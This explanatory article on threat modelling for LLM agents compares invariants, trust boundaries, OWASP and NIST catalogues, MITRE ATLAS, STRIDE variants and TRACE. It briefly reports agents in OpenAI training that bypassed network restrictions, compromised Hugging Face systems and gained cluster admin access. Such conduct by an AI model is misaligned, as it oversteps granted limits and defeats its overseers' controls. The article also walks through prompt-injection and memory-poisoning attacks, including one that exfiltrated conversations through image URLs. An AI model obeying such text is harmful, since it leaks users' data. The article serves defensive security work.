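# Threat Modelling for LLM Agent Deployments: Starting from Invariants and System Edges

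## Background: LLM agents and the parts of a threat model

Threat modelling means deciding, before anyone attacks a system, what it has to protect, how it could fail and what its builders will do about it. Engineers at Microsoft were writing about the practice by 1999, and it developed around software that does the same thing every time it gets the same input. LLM agents work differently. A large language model chooses the next step, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Most of the older practice still applies to agents, but some of it needs changing because of how they run.

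### The agent loop

*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a command-line shell.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. An ordinary program, called the harness, combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to call a tool. For a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no tool request, which can take hundreds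 of calls in a long job.

Suppose a small online shop runs an agent with tools that read the support inbox, query the order database and send email. A customer emails to ask where her parcel is. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, and the model requests the newest message. The harness fetches the email and appends it to the prompt. The model then requests the order linked to the customer's address, and the harness runs the query and appends the result. Finally, the model requests a reply giving the delivery date, and the harness sends it. The context, meaning all the text the model reads before its next step, now contains the shop's instructions, an email from a member of the public and a row from a private database, one after another.

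### Prompt injection

Nothing inside the model keeps those pieces of text apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and at that level there is no difference between an instruction and a piece of data. Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which mark one part of a query as the command and the rest as data, so that the database never runs the data. Models have no equivalent. A harness labels parts of the prompt by role, and in Codex a system message ranks above a user message. But the label only indicates how much weight a part should get, and cannot stop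 the model from acting on the wrong part.

Prompt injection exploits this. Someone other than the user or the operator puts text where the agent will read it, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction. Suppose the next email to the shop ends with a line asking the assistant to look up another customer's last order and include the home address in its reply. If the model complies, the harness runs the query and sends the email, both of which are routine steps for the agent. The attacker doesn't need a database password because the agent already has access. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. David C considers language models inherently confusable. He thinks designers can reduce the risk and the damage but doubts that they can ever remove the flaw.

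Real attacks tend to be less blunt than the shop example. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring, with a few ordinary action items, but it states in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Criminals use prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

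An agent that ignored every instruction in the outside text it reads would be safe from injected instructions but nearly useless. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of tool documentation, which an agent has to read to learn how to call the tool. Some outside text must therefore be able to change what the agent does.

Models have become much harder to fool. According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Small models are less resistant to persistent attackers. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained small models to resist injection. Off-the-shelf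 attacks then succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still broke up to 10% of 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). A shop that answers email from strangers gives an attacker as many tries as he likes, so its threat model should assume that one will work and cover what happens next.

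### The four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out four questions that organise most current threat modelling practice. Shostack developed them between 2006 and 2014 and is particular about their wording.

1. "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer with a drawing of the system. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because the second word tempts people to analyse everything that already exists, where changes are expensive, when they could look at the part they are changing now.

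2. "What can go wrong?" The phrasing is loose on purpose, so that people with no security training can answer. Structured aids exist as well, among them STRIDE (a list of six threat types) and the risk lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

3. "What are we going to do about it?" A team can add a safeguard, drop the feature, accept the risk or pass it to someone else. Shostack avoids asking how to "fix" the problem, since a fix is only one of the options.

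4. "Did we do a good job?" This covers whether the work was effective and also whether it was worth the time it took. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, has "a good enough job" here. He grants that the softer version suits beginners, but thinks it takes attention away from the long run.

### Assets, threats, invariants and controls

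The questions do not specify what form the answers should take, and teams that answer them in general terms ("we must protect customer data") often find that they have agreed on very little. The terms below are meant to make the answers more exact.

An asset is something worth protecting, and a threat is a way an asset could be harmed. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, advises teams to start by listing their assets. Its list includes some that people forget, such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions.

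An invariant is a property of the whole system that must stay true whatever the model does, worded so that anyone can recognise a breach. For the shop, one invariant might be "An email from the agent contains order data only about the customer who owns the address it goes to." A tester can tell whether the system failed by reading a sent email and looking up the address, whereas "customer data" only names an asset and doesn't give her a condition to check.

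*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), a threat modelling method that came out of security work on blockchain systems, treats invariants as the missing link between assets and threats. Beyer argues that without invariants, teams rate a threat by how technical or new the component looks, when they should rate it by what the threat would break. The definition refers to the "whole system" because harmless actions can combine into a breach. In the shop, querying an order and sending an email are each harmless, but querying one customer's order and then emailing it to another customer is a breach, and a check that looks at single actions will miss it. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes security more generally as a property of an agent's behaviour over time and across components.

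A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a breach of an invariant. For example, the shop's harness could attach the sender's customer number to every database query, so that the database returns only that customer's rows however the model words its request. People often write a control when they mean to write an invariant, such as "The agent filters incoming email for injected instructions." An address can leak through a message the filter did not flag even when the filter works as designed, and a team that had recorded the filter as its goal would count that as a pass. Controls also change as products and attackers change, while the invariant should stay the same.

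The table compares the four, assuming the shop later gives its agent a refund tool and a long-term memory.

| Asset | Threat | Invariant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' order records | An email persuades the agent to look up someone else's order | An email contains order data only about the customer it goes to | The harness limits every query to the sender's customer number |
| The shop's money | The model misreads a complaint and refunds the same order twice | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | The payment service rejects any refund above the remaining balance |
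| The agent's memory | A customer's message plants a false rule about refunds | Nothing one customer writes alters how the agent treats another | The harness keeps a separate memory for each customer |

### Edges and trust boundaries

Invariants describe what must hold. To find where one could break, a team needs a map of the system's edges, the places where data, instructions, credentials or authority pass from one part of the system to another. For example, data crosses one edge when the harness copies a database row into the context, and another when the harness records each tool call in the shop's own log.

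A trust boundary is an edge whose two sides deserve different degrees of trust. The path from the support inbox into the context is one, because anyone can write to the inbox and the context steers an agent with access to private records. The path from the harness to the log is an edge but not a trust boundary, provided the same people run both ends with the same care. Beyer also counts trust boundaries as one kind of edge, along with administrators' access paths and the route by which new code reaches a live system. He recommends asking at each crossing what happens if the source is already compromised.

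For agents, Microsoft treats the steps in which the harness assembles the prompt as a security boundary in their own right. These steps combine retrieved documents, old conversations and tool results, each of which comes with an assumption about trust that may not be written down. Microsoft also reports that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the most obvious boundaries.

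### What an agent changes

Microsoft's guidance names three features of AI systems that older threat modelling did not have to deal with.

The first is that outputs vary between runs. The restructuring email worked on ChatGPT half the time, so a tester who tried it once could easily have reported that the system was safe. Microsoft notes that at the scale of a global product, even behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may turn up thousands of times a day. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the outputs are probabilistic while the security properties people want are not. This matters for invariants, because the address either went to the wrong customer or it did not. A team can put a probability on the model's behaviour and still hold the whole system to a yes-or-no standard, as long as something other than the model enforces it.

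LLMs are also biased towards following instructions. Developers train them to be helpful and compliant, so they tend to follow instructions in their input regardless of who wrote them. This makes prompt injection easy, because an attacker needs only a plausible request and no flaw in the code.

The third feature is reach, which grows with every tool and with memory. A new tool may fall outside the protections that cover the old ones. In Codex, for example, the sandbox that restricts files and network access applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin explains. Memory extends reach over time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities among others, describes a case involving ChatGPT's Mac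 app. Text in an untrusted document or website could plant an instruction in the app's saved memories that made it send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, in the web address of an invisible image. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, experts said that planted memories can lie dormant for weeks, though so far mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique.

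### Harm without an attacker

Agents can do damage even when nobody is attacking them, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. Infosecurity Magazine reports that security staff worry about agents with too many permissions deleting users' files, and gives the OpenClaw agent as its example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious case, which occurred during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around their network restrictions. Without direction from any outside attacker, they then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Users also cause harm, often innocently, by relying on a wrong answer or using the system for something its designers didn't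 intend.

An invariant describes an outcome regardless of its cause, so it covers attacks, model mistakes and user misuse. If the shop's agent emails one customer's address to another, it breaks the invariant whether a hidden instruction prompted the email, the model mixed up two orders or an employee asked for the wrong report. The team can therefore write one rule and look for controls that work against all three causes.

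An agent can make a poor decision that breaks no stated invariant, such as putting the wrong delivery date in an email. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a secure agent platform, classes such decisions as reliability problems and leaves them out of its security model. If wrong dates do the shop enough harm, somebody should write an invariant about them. Otherwise, the ordinary quality testing that the shop needs anyway should cover them.

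### The order of work

The team starts with the invariants because it cannot judge how serious a weakness is until it knows what must not break. It then maps the edges and marks which of them are trust boundaries. To set priorities, it asks at each edge which invariants a failure there would breach and how bad the result would be. After setting priorities, it chooses controls and decides which edges to put them on. Finally, people try to break the invariants with the controls in place. The team returns to the earlier steps whenever a new tool or data source changes the map. Beyer's method follows a similar order, but it records invariants and edges in the same step and has a senior reviewer approve them before anyone lists threats. His evidence for the method comes from professional practice, and he has not yet compared it with other methods in a controlled study.

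## Using control catalogues: what they cover and what they leave out

Many teams start from a published list rather than from their own system. A control catalogue is a general list, written for many systems, that a team checks its own system against. Some catalogues list risks, meaning things that can go wrong. Others list controls to put in place, and others record the techniques that attackers use. The difference matters because a team can agree with every risk on a list without putting any protection in place.

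### Lists of risks: the two OWASP Top 10s

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduce the ten entries and name a real incident for six of them.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
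| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far outside its role | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted memories change the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
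| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on its own direction | Replit |

The Top 10 for LLM Applications is older and covers language models in any kind of software. OWASP released its third version on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection comes first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. The remaining seven entries are supply chain risks, data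 and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing time and money), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the indexes that models search for documents, and improper handling of the model's output.

Earlier versions were based entirely on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, its founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project used automated classifiers to identify 6,639 incidents with enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leads chose this weighting because "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

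Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. The project leads attribute this to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean attacks reach a public database. They may well be right, but the low count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims rarely reported such attacks or if the attacks were rare. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters placed it near the bottom.

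A team with an agent needs both the LLM list and the agentic list. The project leads limit the LLM list to models used as components of an application, and refer readers to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), they also warn that neither list covers everything on its own.

### Lists of controls: NIST and the Agent Control Standard

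*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST. It covers every type of information system, and threats ranging from hostile attacks to natural disasters. Because the catalogue is so broad, NIST also produces overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to one technology or situation. It plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. A search for these overlays may need two project names, because COSAiS became COSIS in October 2026 after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing.

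Teams deploying LLM agents cannot use these overlays yet. In its January release plan, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last of five and expected to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting. As of its 20 October update, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify, such as software that scores job applications).

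The outline gives an idea of the format, in which each control has an identifier, the stages of the system's life it applies to, the assumptions behind it and guidance for the particular use. For example, under AC-06 (least privilege), an organisation works out the minimum access rights that users, services, models and data pipelines need. NIST assumes that the organisation already has its "moderate" baseline of ordinary security controls in place, which many small companies will not. The outline also includes threat modelling as a control, SA-11(02), so a team that adopts the overlay still needs a threat model.

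NIST builds the overlays by matching its taxonomy of attacks on AI to the controls in SP 800-53. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft will probably influence the agent overlay.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is more of a technical specification than a list. It describes how agent platforms should provide hooks, which are points in the loop where other software can inspect a step and apply a policy to it. The standard began as a separate open-source project, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced its donation to OWASP in September 2026. Pillar Security, which contributed to the standard, describes a small mandatory core with optional layers for functions such as keeping a live inventory of components and tracking where data came from. A team that adopts the standard gets a place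 to enforce its rules but still has to write them. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor supports.

### A record of attacker techniques: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public record of attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as stealing credentials or getting data out. It groups techniques, the ways of reaching those goals, under these tactics. Many techniques are tagged for predictive, generative or agentic AI. Zenity, a company that secures agents, worked with MITRE to add 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques. One is context poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the text an agent reads in order to change its answers or actions.

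Each technique also has a maturity rating. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" require stronger evidence. A team with little time can start with the techniques that have the agentic tag and a "Realized" rating.

ATLAS can also be used to study a single product. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent to ATLAS, diagrammed the order of their steps and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers depend on. This is closer to a threat model than a bare list is, because it starts from a particular system. But the study cannot determine what each user should protect, since someone with tax records on the machine has different things to lose from someone who keeps only recipes there.

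### What a team can and cannot learn from ASI01

Goal hijack (ASI01) is the entry closest to prompt injection. The security company Aikido summarises it as an attacker changing an agent's objectives or decisions through malicious text, which might arrive in an email, PDF, meeting invitation or web page. The advice is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, filter it for injections, limit what the tools can do and involve a human. Zealynx, another security company, recommends the human check only for high-stakes actions.

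Suppose a company runs a hiring agent that reads the CVs applicants upload, looks up interviewers' notes on a shared drive, emails candidates and books interviews in a calendar. A recruiter who had never heard of prompt injection would learn from ASI01 that a CV can contain hidden instructions. She would still need someone who knows the company to identify which of its data matters most. Sending an applicant their own CV hurts nobody, but sending them the interviewers' frank notes or the salary a rival candidate asked for could do harm.

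She also would not learn which flow carries the attack. An attack can enter through the upload form, which is the obvious route, or through the message a candidate can type when declining an interview slot, which the agent reads as calendar data. Information can leave through the emails or the description field of each invitation, since candidates see both. ASI01 lists meeting invitations as a possible way in, but it cannot include the fact that information can also leave through them in this system.

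The ASI01 entry is least useful for deciding when a control is sufficient. Suppose the company has a recruiter approve every outgoing email and counts the human check as done. A hidden instruction in a CV could still make the agent copy an interviewer's notes into a calendar invitation, which nobody reviews. Limiting the agent's tools is similarly hard to judge, because the agent needs the notes to choose the next interviewer and the entry can't specify where to set the limit. The company can judge its controls only against an invariant, such as "Nothing a candidate receives contains interviewers' notes or another candidate's details." Email approval alone doesn't guarantee this, because the agent can also send candidates calendar invitations.

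### The case for catalogues

Experts can overlook threats. In the 2026 OWASP vote, hundreds of practitioners ranked misinformation far below its rank in the incident record. The hiring company could easily make the same mistake by preparing for malicious CVs and never asking what happens when the agent invents a qualification. Structured methods have gaps too. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three of them with OWASP's LLM list and found that all three missed system prompt leakage. It only checked the methods against the list, so it cannot show how much the methods found that the list lacks.

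Catalogues also give developers, auditors and suppliers a shared name for each problem, such as ASI06. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, which saves work for a company that already reports against one of them. Microsoft (2026) presents its Agent Governance Toolkit as the first to address all ten agentic risks, and a customer can at least check the claimed coverage entry by entry.

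The lists are free and short, and a developer with no security training can use them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests turning each entry into a set of tests. The tester writes a few starting prompts, varies them by paraphrase, translation or disguise, decides in advance what counts as a failure, and notes how to fix it. For the hiring agent, the tests might be a dozen CVs containing the same hidden request in different languages and layouts, which would take an afternoon.

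Auditors like catalogues because they can ask for evidence of each numbered control and compare one supplier with another. A threat model that a team wrote for its own system takes longer to read and is harder to compare with anyone else's.

### The case against starting from one

OWASP ranks the entries in its LLM list and, as DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) explains, sorts them into entry points, amplifiers and final impacts, so critics are not quite fair to it when they complain that a checklist gives every item the same weight. But the ranking is for the industry as a whole. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although OWASP had widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP project DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent. If an agent's output goes straight into a command-line terminal, its owners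 should still worry a great deal about output handling.

A tick also records only that a control exists. The hiring company had its human check and could have shown an auditor the approval log, but the notes still leaked through the calendar. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, criticises the OWASP lists as narrow, short on detail about how attacks appear in practice, and hard to turn into controls. A longer and more detailed catalogue might well help with the first two problems, but it would still not list this company's calendar as a way for data to leave.

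The most serious objection is that a breach can combine actions that are each allowed. The hiring agent is allowed to read the notes and to send invitations, and the breach happens when it does one after the other and the candidate receives the notes. A reader could file this under goal hijack, tool misuse or sensitive information disclosure, and would find different advice under each. If the model muddled two documents with no attacker involved, goal hijack would not apply, yet the candidate would be reading the same notes. People who work with the lists know that entries combine. Zealynx, for instance, calls goal hijack a gateway that does its full damage together with code execution, tools that hold credentials or a compromised supplier. The combinations a given agent allows depend on its tools and connections, so the team has to find them on its own map. Beyer's complaint that threat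 modelling methods never name their invariants also applies to catalogues.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, raised a different worry with ReversingLabs. He expects security staff who hear "contain the damage" to add another gate in front of the agent. He objects that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would focus instead on noticing failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Gates do accumulate, and the email approval is one that achieved little. But noticing comes too late for some harms. For example, the company cannot take the notes back once a candidate has read them.

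### Deriving the model first, then checking for omissions

It is better to derive the threat model from the system before opening the catalogue. For each entry, the team then asks where in its own system this could happen and which invariant it would break.

For the hiring agent, ASI01 adds nothing if the team has already marked the CV upload and the calendar as trust boundaries. ASI06 does not apply as long as the agent keeps no memory between applications, and the team records that reason so that anyone who later adds memory knows to revisit it. Unbounded consumption covers a case the team had missed, an applicant who runs up the bill by uploading hundreds of enormous CVs, so the team adds an invariant that caps what one applicant can cost. ASI09 may reveal another omission if the recruiter approves emails based on the agent's own summary without opening them.

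OWASP's project leads advise readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. This advice fits this order, because a team has to decide what is important before it can follow it.

Defenders of checklists reasonably argue that small teams may never do more than work through a list. Three people with a product to ship will not spend a week on diagrams, and reading a checklist will protect them better than a threat model they never write. Some of the advice also works without any model of the system. Infosecurity Magazine notes that OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. These limits make almost any agent safer. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if an agent can access only one record, an attacker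 who fools it gains very little, and the company has a log entry to investigate rather than a major breach. NIST makes its overlays voluntary and invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

Such a team can still get more from the list with little extra effort. Before opening it, they can write one sentence about what must never happen, then note beside each tick where the control sits and which route it covers. The hiring company would have had to write "outgoing email" next to its human check, and somebody might then have asked about the calendar.

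## Choosing a threat-modelling method

A team that works from its own system still needs a procedure for finding threats. The established procedures differ mainly in whether the team looks first at the parts of a diagram, what matters most to the business, the people and programs with power over the system, or the layers of an AI product. The hiring agent is a useful test of these procedures because its leak was easy to miss. The agent copied interviewers' notes into a calendar invitation, and it had permission to read the notes and to send the invitation.

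### STRIDE by element and by interaction

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE in a Microsoft memo in 1999. Each of its six threat types breaks a property that people want from software.

| Threat type | Property it breaks | Example for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone applies in another person's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | An applicant changes a CV after the recruiter has screened it |
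| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | Nobody can establish whether the agent or a recruiter sent a rejection |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A candidate reads an interviewer's notes |
| Denial of service | Availability | Hundreds of enormous CVs hold up all the others |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A line in a CV gets the agent to use its access on the applicant's behalf |

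The team first draws a data-flow diagram of the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data flows between them. In the per-element variant, it then uses a chart to see which threat types apply to each element. The chart lists spoofing and repudiation for outside parties, all six types for processes, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data flows. Data stores have the same three threat types as data flows, and may also have repudiation. For each pairing of element and threat type, the team tries to think of a realistic attack, discusses whether it could work and writes it down if it could. Finally, the team ranks the threats and ends up with a table of each one's location, type, attack scenario and priority.

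Suppose the diagram of the hiring agent has two outside parties, one process, three data stores and eight flows. The chart then gives up to 46 pairings to discuss. One is information disclosure on the flow that carries the invitation to the candidate, so a careful team could find the leak there. But people usually take disclosure on a data flow to mean that an outsider intercepts it, and the candidate is the intended recipient. The team might easily write "encrypt the connection" and move on.

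In the per-interaction variant, the team examines a sender, a receiver and what passes between them together. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, give the example of a home sensor that sends readings to a gateway with no log. The gateway's side can later deny having received them, a threat that is hard to notice when looking at either device alone. This variant would help with the hiring agent because the team would consider the candidate and the contents of the invitation together. However, the notes enter the agent's context through a different interaction, so the team would still have to connect the two interactions. The variant also needs a much larger chart, and Shostack considers it better suited to experts.

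Experiments with students have not settled whether the per-element or the per-interaction variant is better. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) reports the original experiment, with 110 participants, in which the per-element teams averaged 4.35 correct threats an hour and the per-interaction teams 3.27. Mbaka and Tuma repeated it with 45 master's students, who worked mostly in pairs on a home monitoring system for about two hours. In the repeat, the per-element teams averaged 2.5 and the per-interaction teams 3.57. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent to within half a threat an hour, and could not show that they were.

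The teams differed much more than the variants did. The per-interaction teams found between zero and almost eleven correct threats per hour. The original experiment found a difference in recall (the share of the real threats that a team found), but the repeat did not measure it. On this evidence, a team may as well use whichever variant it finds easier.

Beyer's more basic complaint, which applies to both variants of STRIDE, is that the six types do not cover whether the person or program behind an action had permission for it. The hiring agent had permission, and so did everyone who took part in the leak except, arguably, the applicant.

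### Deciding what matters before looking for threats

A team using STRIDE ranks threats in the final step, so it can spend hours on threats that it then discards. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, tested eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk first, in a case study at Volvo. They applied it to a system that lets a driver or technician connect a phone to a WiFi dongle in a truck, download new software from a central store and install it in the truck's control unit.

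An eSTRIDE team adds information to the data-flow diagram before it looks for threats. It marks each important asset, its source and destination, and whether its confidentiality, integrity and availability are each of high, medium or low priority. It also notes the type of each connection and any protection it assumes is already in place. Then it follows each asset that has a high-priority property from source to destination, and considers only the threat types that could damage that property.

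A longer paper by the same group, also titled *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, works through the truck example. Integrity is the high priority for the update, because a truck that installs altered software could be dangerous, while the software itself is not very confidential. The team can therefore skip information disclosure and denial of service. It keeps tampering, and also spoofing and elevation of privilege, because an attacker could use either to alter the software. If the team assumes that the connection is encrypted and that both ends prove their identity, it can also skip attacks that impersonate the download service, but it still has to consider fake dongles and fake control units. In effect, the team started with a rough invariant, "The truck installs only software that the manufacturer released", and used it to decide which threats to consider.

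Seven experts took part at Volvo. Three used ordinary STRIDE and four, including a trainee in threat analysis, used eSTRIDE. Each team had three hours of training, then up to six hours over two days to draw and analyse the same system.

| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Confirmed as correct | 12 | 13 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 |
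| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Confirmed threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The STRIDE team's list was twice as long, but 15 of its threats, more than half, had neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. For example, the team wrote "The phone can be hacked" without discussing how. The eSTRIDE team had also discussed eight of those 15, thought of an attack for each, and decided that the attack would not work.

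The eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, plus four more, but it missed six confirmed threats of medium or low priority. It didn't find the high-priority threats any faster, because it spent its first working day on the diagram and found only one that day. The STRIDE team found three of its four that day and finished the job about an hour early. Tuma and colleagues report no difference in productivity.

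With only one team per method, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the people using it. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and the STRIDE team's expert on the truck system arrived half an hour late one day. The researchers picked the teams, and four of the five authors had invented eSTRIDE, including the one who graded the reports. If the teams had swapped methods, the same four people might have found eight serious threats with ordinary STRIDE. The productivity finding is just as weak, because two teams are also too few to show that the methods are equal.

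A study this small can show that a result is possible and suggest why it happened. Experienced people who worked very quickly, though not carelessly, produced 15 entries that nobody could assess, which is a reason to treat long lists with some suspicion. The researchers also transcribed nine hours of recordings, in which the eSTRIDE team discussed in more detail how an attack would work and whether it was feasible. This plausibly explains the better result, and other teams can do the same with little effort.

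The longer paper adds a second company, which develops and tests self-driving technology. Its participants were mostly new to security, and they brought the total to 15 people in four teams. Overall, the eSTRIDE teams again found about twice as many high-priority threats in the same time, and security expertise had only a small effect. The second pair of teams strengthens the evidence, but the authors still have an interest in the outcome.

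Grading rules also affect precision, the share of assessed threats that were correct. The Volvo graders set aside vague threats, so both teams scored 100%. Mbaka and Tuma counted student threats without a description as wrong, and their teams averaged about 40%. If the Volvo graders had counted the 15 vague entries as wrong, the STRIDE team would have scored 44%, close to the students' average.

### Starting from the business or from the assets

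PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) begins even further from the diagram, with the objectives of the business. The team then sets the technical scope, breaks the application into parts, analyses the threats, looks for weaknesses, models attacks that would exploit them, and works out the risk and impact. This connects each technical attack to a loss that managers care about. For the hiring company, that loss might be a legal claim from a rejected candidate, or interviewers who stop writing honest notes. Beyer credits PASTA with making this connection explicit but considers the method heavy and says it demands a lot of expertise.

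Asset-centred modelling starts from the things worth protecting. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) present a version they developed at Intel for AI systems. They define an adversarial capability as a specific degree of control over an asset, or visibility into it, that an attacker has or could gain. Reading the training data and adding to it are separate capabilities, because an attacker may be able to do only one of them.

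For each stage of the product's life, the team lists the assets and the capabilities an attacker could gain over each one. For components from outside, such as a model that another company trained, it writes down what it assumes and why. A developer might reasonably assume less tampering with a widely studied model than with one from an anonymous account. The team also keeps a list of known attacks and the capabilities each one requires. An attack is in scope if an attacker could gain all of those capabilities. For each attack that is out of scope, the team records which required capability the attacker could not gain.

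Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the example of an image filter that blocks offensive adverts. In a backdoor attack, someone teaches the filter to pass any image that contains a hidden pattern. The attacker must be able both to add examples to the training data and to submit adverts that contain the pattern, so an attacker who can poison the data but cannot buy advertising space will fail.

This way of breaking down an attack suits the hiring agent quite well. To cause the leak, an attacker must be able to add text to the agent's context and read something the agent writes after it has seen the notes. Every applicant who reaches an interview can do both. When a new attack appears, the team can also reuse its list of capabilities instead of analysing the whole product again. But the team can match only attacks that are already in the collection, and the method is designed for adversaries,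 so it doesn't cover an agent that mixes up two documents by itself.

### TRACE: what each actor can cause

Beyer developed TRACE at Oak Security through work on Web3 services, which are built on blockchains. A few people with signing keys often control large sums of money in these services. TRACE is named after the five types of object a team has to list.

- Threat actors are people or programs with the ability, incentive or authority to affect the system, such as applicants, insiders and suppliers.
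- Roles are positions of power inside the organisation. The hiring agent holds one, and so does the recruiter who approves its emails.
- Assets include authority and the ability to keep operating, as well as data and money.
- Critical invariants are the standard by which the team later ranks threats.
- Edges cover transfers of value and trust as well as of data and control.

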